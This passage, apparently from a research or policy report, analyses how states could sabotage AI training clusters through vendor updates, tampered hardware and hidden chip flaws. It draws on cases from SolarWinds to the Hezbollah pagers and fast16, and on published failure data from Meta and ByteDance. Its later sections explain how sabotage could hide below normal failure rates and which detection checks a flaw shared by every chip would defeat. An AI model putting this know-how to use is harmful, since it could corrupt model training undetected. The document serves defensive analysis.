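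Six days later, CrowdStrike had 97% as many Windows sensors (the copies of Falcon on customers' computers) online as before the accident. The figure reached about 99% after ten days, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), and the number of sensors online normally varies by about 1% from week to week. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed computers that had recovered must have been lower.

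The accident had no attacker, and the file did no lasting damage to hardware. The accident is therefore a better guide to how far a bad update can spread than to how long recovery from sabotage would take. A saboteur could overwrite firmware, as the Viasat attackers did with the modems' memory, or attack again during the repairs.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Entry point | How the change arrived | Number reached | Number selected | Effect | Attribution |
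|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Unknown | Signed updates, altered before signing | Up to 18,000 customers | Fewer than 100 | Spying | Russia's SVR, named by the US government |
| ASUS, 2018 | Unknown; the hackers had use of signing certificates | Signed updates from ASUS's servers | 500,000 to over 1 million computers (estimates) | About 600 | Probably spying | Probably Chinese hackers, according to private researchers and press |
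| FIRESTARTER, 2025–2026 | Two flaws in Cisco firewalls | Direct installation by the hackers | Unknown | One US agency confirmed | Spying | A state-sponsored group; CISA named no country |
| NotPetya, 2017 | M.E.Doc's update traffic | False updates, then spread between networks | Unknown | No effective selection | Permanent loss of data | Russia's GRU, named by the US and EU |
| Viasat, 2022 | Badly configured VPN appliance | Legitimate management commands | Several thousand customers in Ukraine, tens of thousands elsewhere | The same customers | Disabled modems | Russia, named by the UK, EU and US |
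| CrowdStrike, 2024 (accident) | None | Automatic configuration update | About 8.5 million computers | None | Crashes | No attacker |

An update channel reaches many customers but usually delivers the same file to all of them, so the hackers had to add their own way of selecting targets. They exploited fewer than one in 180 of the customers who downloaded the altered Orion, and about one in 800 to one in 1,700 of the ASUS computers, depending on the estimate. The other copies were useless to the hackers and gave investigators more chances to find the backdoor. Intercepting a shipment reaches far fewer machines but lets a spy choose them in advance.

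The destructive attacks were less selective. More of Viasat's disconnected customers were outside Ukraine than in it, and NotPetya shut down hospital systems in Pennsylvania. A saboteur who wants to hit every target at once has less opportunity to choose among them than a spy, who can wait until a backdoor sends back data before deciding whom to investigate.

An accelerator vendor could choose its targets more precisely than these hackers did. Each Nvidia GPU has its own key, so a malicious update could in principle carry a list of target chips, as the ASUS backdoor carried a list of network adapters. The vendor would also know who bought the chips, although resale and smuggling would make its records unreliable. But the list can expose the operation. The ASUS hackers hashed the adapters' addresses to hide them, and Kaspersky still recovered every address whose hash it found.

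States have used these channels for spying more often than for destruction, though there are too few cases to calculate a meaningful rate. The true imbalance is probably greater than the table shows, because victims notice destruction at once while some spying is never discovered. Slow or subtle corruption of results would also be hard to discover, so its absence from these cases is weak evidence that no state has tried it.

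Both destructive attacks were part of Russia's conflict with Ukraine, and the attack on Viasat came on the first day of the full-scale invasion. This fits Axelrod and Iliev's prediction that a state will save its access for high stakes. But the division of labour inside Russia's government may explain the pattern just as well. The GRU serves the armed forces, whereas the SVR collects foreign intelligence and so had little reason to disrupt the SolarWinds customers it was spying on.

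These cases also show that a state does not need its own supplier to compromise software updates. Russia used American and Ukrainian companies against the United States and Ukraine, and the hackers who compromised ASUS, if they were Chinese, used a Taiwanese company. Ukraine's use of a domestic supplier, M.E.Doc, did not protect it from NotPetya. A Chinese cluster built from Huawei accelerators could likewise receive a malicious update if American hackers broke into Huawei's build system.

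These cases cannot show whether the United States or China would order one of its own companies to sabotage a customer. The nearest precedent is still Crypto AG, which involved only spying. The cases also do not substantiate Iran's 2026 accusation against American vendors. But they would give a government that did order such sabotage a useful excuse. If investigators found a malicious update with a vendor's real signature, the vendor could plausibly blame hackers, as ASUS and SolarWinds truthfully did.

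### How a training cluster differs

A careful cluster operator has defences that most of these victims lacked. It can cut its servers off from the public internet, delay updates until other customers have tried them, and install them on a few machines first. There is little public information about how consistently AI developers take these precautions. Nvidia's published procedure for its GB200 racks does allow them, because the operator installs the firmware itself.

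Restricting a cluster's internet access protects it much less against sabotage than against spying. SolarWinds customers who ran Orion on isolated servers were safe because the backdoor could not receive instructions or send data out. But a malicious update can sabotage a cluster without a connection if it carries its own timer or counter.

Delaying updates works best when the damage is obvious. An operator who had waited two hours before accepting CrowdStrike's file would have avoided the crash. Avoiding SUNBURST would have required a delay of about nine months, from the first altered version in March 2020 to the backdoor's public disclosure that December. Avoiding the ASUS backdoor would also have required about nine months, from June 2018 to March 2019. Meanwhile, the operator's machines would have kept every flaw that the newer versions fixed, and the attackers behind FIRESTARTER got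 in through flaws of that kind. Delay also relies on another customer being harmed first. If a malicious update activates only on a list of one company's chips, other customers will see nothing unusual, however long that company waits.

Staged rollout limits the damage in a similar way. If an operator with 10,000 servers first updates 1% of them, an update that disables machines within an hour will affect only 100 servers. An update designed to disable them after a month will pass this test and reach all 10,000. After its accident, CrowdStrike added stages to its own deployment process, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). The faulty file was a configuration update, not a new version of the program, so an operator's staging also has to cover small automatic updates.

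Linux computers escaped the CrowdStrike accident because they did not use the faulty file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. Most AI clusters run Linux, but Linux computers escaped by luck. An AI cluster is far more uniform than the world's office computers, so a fault in its accelerator firmware could affect every server.

If its machines have only crashed, a cluster should recover faster than CrowdStrike's customers did, because the machines are in one place and engineers on site can reinstall their software through the BMCs. The training run can then resume from its last checkpoint. Recovery would be much harder if the update had damaged the BMCs or made the accelerators unusable. Viasat could ship nearly 30,000 replacement modems because the modems were cheap and it had a willing supplier. A Chinese operator that lost 30,000 American accelerators would have to ask the company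 it suspected for replacements, and the sale would be subject to the export rules of the US government, which it would also suspect.

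## Hardware altered before delivery

A state that alters equipment before delivery does not have to break into the customer's network afterwards. American, West German and Israeli intelligence services have altered cipher machines, network equipment and pagers in this way. The best-known accusation involving servers, that Chinese spies added chips to an American company's motherboards, remains unproven.

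### Crypto AG

As Crypto AG's secret owners, the CIA and West German intelligence could weaken its cipher machines at the design stage. The company supplied some 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan, according to SecurityWeek. It reportedly sold both secure and weakened machines. Switzerland was among the few countries that received secure ones, according to Swissinfo's *Investigation opened into Swiss encryption firm linked to CIA*. The owners could therefore choose which customers to target, without handling individual machines or exposing friendly governments' messages.

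The evidence for the operation is unusually strong because journalists drew on a classified CIA history of it and the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (GPDel) then investigated. The committee found that Swiss intelligence had known about Crypto AG's ownership since 1993 and used this knowledge to decrypt foreign messages, but had not told the responsible minister, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020). It concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for the company's activities. A buyer that chooses a supplier from a neutral country over American and Chinese ones is therefore not necessarily safe.

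The two owners judged the risk of exposure differently, and the CIA continued the operation after the German service left in 1993. The intelligence expert Erich Schmidt-Eenboom said in DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm* that Iran's arrest of a Crypto AG salesman in 1992 was one reason the German service left.

### Intercepted shipments

The NSA has altered equipment without owning the supplier. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), a leaked article from the agency's internal newsletter, describes how it did this through interdiction. The NSA intercepted servers, routers and other network devices on their way to its targets and took them to a secret location. Staff there installed beacon implants, designed to contact the NSA from inside the target's network, then repackaged the devices and sent them on. One beacon contacted the agency after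 several months and gave it a way to explore the network. The article, written by an NSA department head, rates these operations among the most productive of the agency's hacking unit.

According to Techdirt's *Cisco Goes Straight To The President To Complain About The NSA*, a photograph published with the NSA article shows a box with Cisco's logo, and Cisco complained to the American president. Customers could do little with the disclosure. Cisco notes in *Customer Recommendations* that the leak did not identify specific Cisco products or any implant techniques, and the NSA article does not give the number of devices altered.

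Some implants can be installed without intercepting the hardware in transit. Schneier on Security's *HEADWATER* (2014) reproduces an entry from a leaked NSA catalogue that describes a backdoor for selected Huawei routers. NSA staff would send the backdoor over the internet and install it in the router's start-up memory. The entry is good evidence that the United States developed firmware implants for Chinese equipment, but it does not show how often the NSA used this one.

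American authorities have also hidden location trackers in shipments of AI servers, two people with direct knowledge told Reuters in August 2025 (carried in Maritime Professional's *Uncle Sam is Watching*, 2025). They said the authorities tracked only selected shipments under investigation, to detect chips on their way to China in breach of export rules. Five other people in the server trade knew of trackers in shipments from makers such as Dell and Supermicro, usually in the packaging. Two of them described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips that had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and even inside the servers.

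These accounts are anonymous, and Dell said it knew of no such government programme. But the tactic dates back to at least 1985, when American customs officers put a tracker in a crate of Hughes Aircraft equipment, according to a court decision. An affidavit in a 2025 smuggling case quotes a message telling one of the defendants to look carefully for trackers on servers with Nvidia H200 chips. The message shows that smugglers feared trackers, but not that they found any on those servers.

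Reuters' accounts of hidden trackers matter for sabotage because whoever put them inside the servers must have been able to open the servers before delivery, and installing an implant would need the same access. A tracker does not change how a chip computes, and none of Reuters' sources described altered chips or firmware. Hidden trackers work without the customer's cooperation, unlike the software location checks that Nvidia offers. Two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly search diverted servers for trackers. Altered firmware would be harder for them to find because it adds no parts.

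### The pagers and radios

On 17 September 2024, nearly 3,000 pagers exploded in Lebanon. They belonged to people connected with Hezbollah, the Iran-backed armed movement and political party. *Mannen som forsvant* (Svendsen, 2026), an investigation for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, reports that the explosions killed 12 people, including two children, and injured nearly 2,000. Hezbollah's radios exploded the next day. Together, the two attacks killed 39 people and wounded more than 3,400, according to *How Israel's bulky pager caught Hezbollah unaware* (2024), a Reuters investigation carried by Dawn. Israel has acknowledged responsibility for the pagers, L'Orient Today reports.

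At first it was unclear whether Israel had intercepted an existing shipment or made the pagers itself (Press Herald, 2024). Later investigations found that Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had designed the pager. *Operasjon «Grim Beeper»* (Skille, 2026) cites a New York Times report that an officer proposed the plan in 2018. Hundreds of tests preceded the attack, according to Ynet's *Ex-Mossad chief reveals how Israel protected agents in Iran* (2026).

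The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company, which said it had only licensed its name to BAC Consulting in Hungary. BAC's owner said she was just an intermediary and, under questioning, reportedly pointed to Norta Global, a Bulgarian company owned by a Norwegian citizen. Telex's *Pager blasts* (2024) concluded that both companies appeared to be shells. The Norwegian newspaper VG found that Norta Global had received 18 million kroner, about $1.7 million, from an account at an Israeli bank, according to Onmanorama (2024). But RFE/RL found no import or export records for the company, and Bulgaria's security agency denied that the pagers were made in or exported from Bulgaria. Reuters could not establish where the factory was. Norway's security police found no grounds for further investigation, and nobody has shown that the owners of the two companies knew about the explosives.

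Hezbollah put the pagers it bought through airport security scanners, but they set off no alarm because Mossad had hidden the explosive inside the battery. The battery was not on the market, so Mossad agents also created online shops and forum posts about it. "You want to make sure that if they look, they find something," a former Israeli intelligence officer told Reuters. Hezbollah later noticed that the batteries ran down faster than expected, but was still handing out pagers hours before the attack.

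Israel detonated the pagers when it did because Hezbollah might soon discover the sabotage. Yoav Gallant, Israel's defence minister at the time, said that Israel had killed a Hezbollah member who suspected the pagers and had destroyed testing equipment that arrived in Lebanon, but then learned that Hezbollah was already having some pagers examined. The radios were several times more numerous and were meant to be the main attack, but most were still in warehouses when they exploded, according to Ynet's *New details reveal how Israel protected Hezbollah pager operation after suspicions emerged* (2026). Gallant has reason to criticise the timing, since he says Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, who later dismissed him, cancelled an earlier plan to use the radios. But Netanyahu has also said that Hezbollah was having pagers inspected, and that it sent three to Iran. As Axelrod and Iliev's model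 predicts, Israel settled for a smaller gain once it was about to lose its access.

Yossi Cohen, who became head of Mossad in 2016, claims to have developed this "manipulated equipment method" between 2002 and 2004. He says Israel has such equipment in every country one can imagine, according to JNS's *Pager operations extend to 'every country you can imagine,' ex-Mossad chief says*. Cohen had a book to promote, and nobody outside Mossad can check his claims.

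Chinese buyers of smuggled accelerators are vulnerable to a similar trick. They buy well-known brands through little-known intermediaries with false paperwork, and they can't realistically ask Nvidia whether the seller is genuine.

### The Supermicro dispute

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had arranged for tiny chips to be added to motherboards made for the American server company Supermicro. According to a summary by the trade publication DCD, Amazon had supposedly found the chips while considering buying a smaller company, and Apple had then found one too. *The Long Hack* (Robertson and Riley, 2021), the same reporters' second article for Bloomberg, widened the accusation to cover altered start-up firmware and a malicious update.

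| Claim | Bloomberg's evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Apple found added chips on Supermicro boards in 2015 | Anonymous sources | Both companies say they have never found such chips |
| The FBI warned companies about added chips, and two security firms examined altered boards | Named executives and an adviser, repeating what officials or the firms had told them | Supermicro says no customer or agency ever told it of such a discovery; the FBI declined to comment |
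| The Pentagon found firmware in thousands of servers that sent network data to China in 2010 | Six anonymous former officials | The NSA "cannot confirm" that the incident occurred |
| Hackers entered Intel's network in 2014 through an update from Supermicro's website | An Intel presentation and two people who attended it | Intel confirms a problem in non-Intel software on two systems, with no data loss |

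Apple (2018) denied that it had found malicious chips or deliberately planted vulnerabilities in any server, that it had contacted the FBI about such an incident, or that it was under a gag order. It guessed that Bloomberg had confused the story with a 2016 incident, which Apple considered accidental, involving an infected driver on one Supermicro server in an Apple laboratory. According to MeriTalk, the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's NCSC had no reason to doubt the companies' statements. Supermicro (2021) quotes the director of national intelligence as having seen "no evidence" of manipulation and the NSA as "befuddled" by Bloomberg's 2018 article.

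Nobody has publicly produced an altered Supermicro board, a photograph of an added chip on one, or a forensic report that outsiders could check. An outside review commissioned by Supermicro found no malicious hardware (Menn, 2018). Supermicro (2018) said the sample included the type of motherboard shown in Bloomberg's article. But the company did not tell Bloomberg who had chosen the samples, and Robertson and Riley's sources said the added chips appeared only in small batches, which a sample could easily miss.

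The claim about added chips is therefore weak. Bloomberg interviewed more than 50 people for its second article, but the named sources on the chips were repeating what others had told them. Mukul Kumar, for example, heard about the chips from the FBI when he was security chief at the chip designer Altera, which did not use Supermicro products. Bloomberg's sources attribute the lack of evidence to official secrecy, which is possible, but secrecy would also keep a mistaken story from being corrected. Apple's denial is specific, and investors could have sued the company if it was false. The Intel incident is the best supported of the four claims, but it involved a software download rather than altered hardware.

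Bloomberg's second article also cites sworn testimony about Lenovo from a 2010 criminal case. A former manager of a Marine network centre in Iraq testified that Lenovo laptops sold to the American military had a chip that recorded data and sent it to China. Lenovo said it had been unaware of the testimony and could not assess it, and again nobody has made the hardware public.

### From routers to 100,000 accelerators

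The NSA's method requires people to divert, open, alter and repack each device. No public document gives the time this takes, but if each unit needs four person-hours of work, a team of 50 working eight-hour days could finish 100 units a day.

| Goods | Units | Hours of work | Working days for the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routers for a few targets | 50 | 200 | 0.5 |
| Main network switches or cooling controllers | 300 | 1,200 | 3 |
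| Pagers | 5,000 | 20,000 | 50 |
| Servers with eight accelerators each | 12,500 | 50,000 | 125 |
| Accelerators, one at a time | 100,000 | 400,000 | 1,000 |

The pager figure matches the L'Orient Today report that Hezbollah had bought over 5,000. At this rate, altering every server in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would take about six months, and altering each accelerator separately would take about four years. The customer, carriers and warehouse operators would probably notice the delays.

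Changing only the firmware could be much quicker, taking the team about eight days at 15 minutes a server. But the team would need the signing key, a flaw in the signature check or a less protected part, such as some BMCs. The buyer might also erase the change unknowingly. Apple says it updates all firmware before putting a server into production, which would remove an implant that could not survive an update.

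Altering the product at the factory avoids most of this labour. Once a design includes the implant, each further copy costs almost nothing. Mossad built its pagers this way, and one of Bloomberg's named sources described the supposed Supermicro chip as part of the board's construction rather than soldered on later.

Factory tampering makes it harder to choose the victims, because the same product usually goes to many customers. Crypto AG dealt with this by selling secure machines to some customers and rigged ones to others, and Mossad by setting prices that would put off buyers other than Hezbollah. An American saboteur with Nvidia's cooperation could use a model made only for China, such as the H20, which would put few American or allied customers at risk. There is no evidence that Nvidia has altered the H20 in this way. Smuggled Blackwell chips would be a poorer choice, because American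 companies use the same model.

A saboteur who cannot get into the factory could alter a few critical parts instead. Iran's centrifuges are a precedent. Mohammad Javad Zarif, a senior Iranian official, said that Israel had installed explosives in centrifuge platforms that Iran received, according to ABC News' *Israel supplied Iran with centrifuge platforms containing explosives, top official acknowledges*. Zarif gave no details, but Iran had little to gain by admitting this. In an AI cluster, the equivalent parts would be the main switches, the power equipment or the cooling controllers. A team could alter a few hundred of them in days. The altered parts could stop or slow a training run but would be poorly suited to corrupting a model. An operator with clean spares could also replace them much faster than 100,000 accelerators.

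Chinese companies make circuit boards and optical modules for American clusters, which gives China better access to that hardware at the factory than the NSA's interception teams could have to hardware bound for Chinese clusters. However, it would be difficult to keep any altered parts out of China, because the optical module maker Innolight also supplies Chinese companies, and some of the Chinese boards in Nvidia's products return to China in Nvidia's exports.

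## How often large training runs fail and what sabotage would add

Damage from sabotage, by any route, would appear among the many ordinary faults of a large AI cluster. The usual baseline is Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the job stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of these stops for maintenance such as firmware upgrades. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed roughly 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. GPU failures caused 30.1% and GPU memory faults another 17.2%, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Meta attributed only six interruptions to silent data corruption, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025). Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on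 productive training.

Meta upgraded firmware while the model was training, so an operator may still be accepting new files from its suppliers during an important run. Meta also found that one slow machine can hold up thousands of GPUs, so a saboteur would not have to reach many machines.

The Chinese company ByteDance trains on Nvidia GPUs, so its records describe the kind of cluster that the United States could in principle reach through a supplier. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) reports about 55,000 incidents in three months across 778,135 training jobs of all sizes. Errors from CUDA, Nvidia's GPU software, were the most common, at 36%. In another 17% of incidents, engineers stopped the job to change the code or data. About 11% were "implicit" failures, in which no error message points to a faulty machine. A saboteur would most want to imitate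 these failures, which included 5,506 hangs, 442 slowdowns and 148 cases of invalid numbers. ByteDance still kept a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs productive for up to 97% of the time.

Google also raised the share of time spent on useful training to 97%, from 85%, when it trained its first Gemini model on its own accelerators, according to *Gemini* (2023). Google expected silent data corruption to affect training on that scale every week or two. Meta's six cases in 54 days average one every nine days, a similar rate on different chips. But both companies could count only the errors their engineers noticed.

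### What extra crashes would cost

After a crash, the operator has to repeat the work done since the last checkpoint. Saving checkpoints more often reduces the repeated work, but each save takes time. Suppose that a save halts training for *d* minutes, that the operator saves every *T* minutes, and that failures come every *M* minutes on average. A failure falls on average halfway between two saves, so the share of time lost is about

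*d*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

This is smallest when *T* = √(2*dM*), and the share lost is then

√(2*d*/*M*)

Meta's 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days average one every 186 minutes (*M* = 186). If a save takes one minute, the best interval between saves is about 19 minutes, and about 10% of training time is lost. Doubling the failure rate raises the loss only to about 15%, because the loss grows with the square root of the failure rate.

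The formula leaves out restart time. Wan and colleagues observed that restarting often takes more than 10 minutes on about 10,000 GPUs, so the table adds 10 minutes for each failure.

| Failures compared with Meta's run | Minutes between failures | Lost to saving and repeated work | Lost to restarts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 186 | 10.4% | 5.4% | 15.8% |
| 10% more | 169 | 10.9% | 5.9% | 16.8% |
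| Double | 93 | 14.7% | 10.8% | 25.5% |
| Five times as many | 37 | 23.2% | 26.9% | 50.1% |

Meta lost less than 10% in total, so its own saves and restarts must have been cheaper than the table assumes.

To halve a run's progress through crashes alone, a saboteur would have to cause almost 1,700 extra failures in 54 days, and no operator would mistake that for bad luck. Sabotage that stayed hidden could do much less damage. If failures are independent, a count of 419 typically varies by about 20 in either direction (the square root of the count), so 40 extra failures might go unnoticed. They would waste about 1% of the run, or 13 hours. A constant 1% slowdown would waste about as much time and could be just as hard to notice, since Meta's training speed already varied by 1% to 2% over the day because the GPUs ran more slowly in the midday heat.

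The operator of a new cluster has no earlier failure count to compare with, and it may have to ask the vendor what rate is normal. It also doesn't know how fast the cluster should be. ByteDance's engineers made two long training jobs 1.25 and 1.58 times as efficient by improving the code during the runs. If hidden throttling had made the cluster 5% slower from the first day, the engineers might have assumed that the code needed more tuning, unless other buyers' results showed how fast the same GPUs could run.

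Nvidia's diagnostic tool accidentally slowed a ByteDance job by undoing a setting that locked the GPUs' clock speed. The engineers traced the slowdown to the tool, which suggests that a careful operator can catch some interference of this kind.

Larger clusters fail more often. At Meta's failure rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 would fail about every half hour, and with one-minute saves it would lose a quarter of its time. Operators have therefore shortened the pause for each save. ByteDance's system copies the state of the training run to other machines while the GPUs keep working. In a test on 16,384 GPUs, each save halted training for only 0.02 seconds. With *d* that small, the formula gives a loss of about 0.2% for a cluster of that size at Meta's failure rate.

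Almost all the time lost to a crash is then spent diagnosing it and restarting, so a saboteur would gain more from faults that are hard to trace than from frequent ones. When a fault produced a clear error message, ByteDance's engineers usually located it within 15 minutes. One hang took them more than an hour and a half, and one case of silent data corruption took more than eight hours of tests.

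A saboteur could also make many machines fail together. ByteDance decides how many spare machines to keep ready by assuming that machines fail independently, which gives four spares for a job on 1,024 machines. An implant that disabled 50 machines at once would immediately use up the spares, but the failures would be hard to mistake for chance.

### How operators find silent errors

Silent data corruption usually starts with a physical defect. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) lists defects that factory tests miss, weak parts that fail early, and gradual wear. Some of these cause errors only at certain temperatures, voltages or workloads. A stray particle can also cause a one-time bit flip, and attackers can induce bit flips in some GPU memory. Because the machines in a training job combine their results at every step, one wrong number can affect all of them.

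Operators first try to keep faulty machines out. Ma and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, describe a cloud platform that tests each machine on installation and again when a customer returns it. The tests include a short training run whose output must match stored correct values. But some machines passed and then developed silent errors while training a model.

Once training is under way, the simplest check is to repeat a calculation. Google wrote its software so that the same step always gives exactly the same result on healthy hardware, which let its engineers replay a suspicious step and look for differences. Google also scanned idle machines for silent errors and kept spares to replace faulty ones.

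ByteDance finds a faulty machine by replaying the job on groups of machines. Suppose that one of 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, is faulty. The engineers divide them into six blocks of four consecutive numbers, and the error appears only in the block from 12 to 15. They then regroup the machines by each number's remainder after division by six, and the error appears only in the group of 1, 7, 13 and 19. Machine 13 is the only one in both groups. The method relies on there being only one faulty machine, which is usually the case in ByteDance's experience. The company developed its own tests because Nvidia's diagnostic tool found only 70% of the faults.

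*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Zhejiang University and Huawei, proposes a combination of checks that needs less computation. The system repeats only the calculations whose errors are hardest to notice later, and warns if the two answers differ. For other calculations, it compares each worker (one of the parallel processes that share the training) with the median of the rest. These checks slowed the training of two small language models by 1.65% to 6.76%. Ma and colleagues suggest using a spare copy of the model to repeat a different machine's work at each step.

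### What silent errors do to a model

To study real defects, Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud platform's tests, then trained identical models on each faulty machine and a healthy one. Engineers usually monitor training through the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training data. The loss was nearly identical on faulty and healthy machines, yet the models' weights drifted steadily apart. On one machine, the drift began only at step 450. Even in the worst case, the machines' errors changed the gradient (the corrections to the weights calculated at each step) by only about 5% of its size.

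A model can end up with different weights and still perform as well. When Ma and colleagues trained an existing model further on question-answering tasks, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Their answers differed from that model's no more than if the training data had been shuffled differently. But during one task, the loss jumped on three machines. Two of the models recovered, but on the third machine the jump came near the end of training, and the model got every test question wrong. The healthy machine's model got 91% right.

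These experiments used one machine at a time, and the researchers could not choose where the errors occurred. Other teams have injected errors deliberately. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports that faults in models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters caused jumps in the loss, invalid numbers and lasting changes to the weights. Repeating the latest training step after a warning limited the damage.

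Xia and colleagues found that most errors in the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, caused a sharp change in the loss that then faded. But errors in the calculation that determines which words the model attends to hardly moved the loss at first, and left the largest difference at the end. An operator who watches only the loss could therefore miss the more damaging errors. This makes the subtle sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe more plausible, but the two models in this experiment were about 3,000 times smaller than the largest Llama 3, and the errors were random.

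Tyagi and colleagues, several of whom work at Nvidia, studied permanent defects. They simulated defects in the H100's circuit design, recorded more than 6,000 patterns of error, and injected them into 7,664 training runs. The models tolerated infrequent errors, but faults in some circuits and number formats made training collapse even at moderate rates. The runs averaged about 1.5 GPU-hours each, compared with roughly 21 million for Meta's 54 days, so they provide little evidence about slow effects in a large model.

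The Nvidia study was meant to make GPUs more reliable, but it also shows that a vendor that owns a chip's design can predict which errors a given defect would cause and test whether ordinary monitoring would catch them. A foreign intelligence service without the design would find this much harder.

### fast16

States have built software to produce wrong answers without anyone noticing. In April 2026, the security company SentinelOne disclosed fast16, a sabotage program whose main parts date from 2005. *fast16* (2026), by the company's research team, SentinelLABS, explains that the program ran on Windows 2000 and XP and altered the calculations of selected engineering software. Whenever the computer read a program from disk, fast16 compared its instructions with 101 patterns and, if it found matches, changed the instructions in memory, so an engineer who inspected the program's file on disk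 would have found nothing wrong.

SentinelLABS could not identify the target with certainty and suggested three candidates. In May, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed one of them, LS-DYNA, and added a similar program, AUTODYN. LS-DYNA is an American program that simulates crashes and explosions. The sabotage began only in simulations of high explosives, and only when the simulated material passed a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Symantec says uranium can reach this density only under the shock compression of an implosion bomb. Above that density, fast16 reduced values such as pressure by a proportion that grew as the density rose.

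Engineers misled by Fast16 would probably have concluded that their bomb design did not compress the uranium enough. In Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the physicist David Albright says that a reduction of 1% to 5% would not have looked unusual, and that the aim was to waste time and lower morale. Symantec is less sure that the malware would have fooled an expert, because changing some values and not others makes a simulation inconsistent. Fast16 contained changes for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and its developers seem to have added an older version after a newer one. Perhaps the engineers had gone back to the old version when the new one gave strange results.

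Rerunning a simulation on a second computer would normally expose an error like this, but fast16 copied itself to other computers on the same network, so the second run would probably give the same wrong answer. It did not spread to computers with any of 18 security products that might have detected it.

Nobody has proved who made fast16. It appears in a leaked NSA list of software that the agency's hackers might come across, with a note telling them to carry on. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) describes it as almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American. Albright believes the target was Iran's nuclear weapons programme, and Reversemode's *inside fast16s physics sabotage engine* (2026) describes it as plausible that Iran was using LS-DYNA at the time. The Chinese security company Antiy titled its piece on the disclosure *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber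 Capabilities*. SentinelLABS places fast16 at least five years before Stuxnet, but Zero Day reports that Stuxnet was already in development in 2005, which would mean the two projects ran in parallel.

It is not known whether fast16 delayed anyone's bomb. No one publicly analyzed it for about two decades. Someone uploaded a copy to a public malware database in 2017, and a SentinelOne researcher found it there in 2019. Researchers worked out its purpose only years later, with the help of AI.

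The saboteurs behind Fast16 infected the engineers' computers, and there is no sign that the makers of LS-DYNA or AUTODYN helped them, so Fast16 was not a vendor channel. Their task was also easier in one important respect than corrupting an AI model, because they knew which number the engineers cared about and in which direction to change it. A language model has billions of weights, and Ma and colleagues' results show that a small disturbance may produce a different model that works just as well. A saboteur would have to find a disturbance that reliably makes the model worse.

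### When every chip has the same flaw

Ordinary silent errors do limited harm partly because they are scattered. In a common arrangement, *N* replicas of a model process different data, and the cluster averages their gradients. If one replica's gradient is wrong by an amount *e*, the average is wrong by *e*/*N*. If every replica has its own random error of about that size, the errors partly cancel and the average is wrong by about *e*/√*N*. If every replica has the same error, the average is wrong by the full *e*. With 1,000 replicas, these errors in the average are 0.1%, about 3% and 100% of *e*.

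A constant bias also builds up faster than random errors. Over *K* steps, random errors of size *e* with no preferred direction add up to about *e*√*K*, while a constant bias of the same size adds up to *eK*. After 10,000 steps, the accumulated bias would be about 100 times as large as the accumulated random error. Real training is more complicated because later steps can correct or amplify earlier errors. But experiments with scattered random faults may greatly understate the effect of a small bias in every chip.

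Deliberate errors could also defeat most of the checks that operators use, since replicas with the same flaw agree with each other.

| Check | One faulty machine | The same flaw in every machine |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the calculation on the same chip | Finds one-off errors but misses those that repeat exactly | Misses errors that repeat exactly |
| Replay the step on another machine | Finds errors that recur during the replay | Both machines give the same wrong answer |
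| Compare replicas | Finds errors large enough to stand out | No replica stands out |
| Compare with stored correct answers | Finds defects that appear during the test | Works only if the answers came from unaffected hardware and the test triggers the flaw |
| Replace the machine with a spare | Removes the error | The spare has the same flaw |

The designers of these checks had ordinary faults in mind. Xia and colleagues assume that a fault will not affect both runs of a calculation the same way, ByteDance's search works best when only one machine is faulty, and Tyagi and colleagues simulate one defect at a time. These assumptions suit wear and manufacturing defects, but a hidden circuit in every chip or a malicious signed update on every GPU would violate them.

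An operator could rerun some training steps on another company's accelerators and still miss a small bias, because different chips round numbers and order additions differently, so even healthy machines give slightly different results. Developers also use small training runs to predict how well a large model should perform. If the small runs used the same flawed hardware, the prediction would also be too low, and the large model would seem to perform as expected.

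A shared flaw is also risky for the saboteur. If it repeats exactly, an engineer who suspects it can reproduce it and show it to outsiders, which is often impossible with an intermittent fault.

Operators' fault records cannot show whether a past failure was deliberate. Engineers record symptoms and remedies, so a deliberate crash could appear in ByteDance's figures as another CUDA error. Retrying resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 ByteDance jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each. The company prefers removing suspect machines quickly to diagnosing their exact faults, which keeps its GPUs in use but could leave an implant undiscovered. An identical bias in every chip might not appear in the records.

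Some patterns would justify suspicion, such as failures that began after a firmware update, came from one batch of chips or affected only the most important runs. Meta and ByteDance published failure totals but did not break them down in these ways.

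## Tests of whether imported hardware is clean

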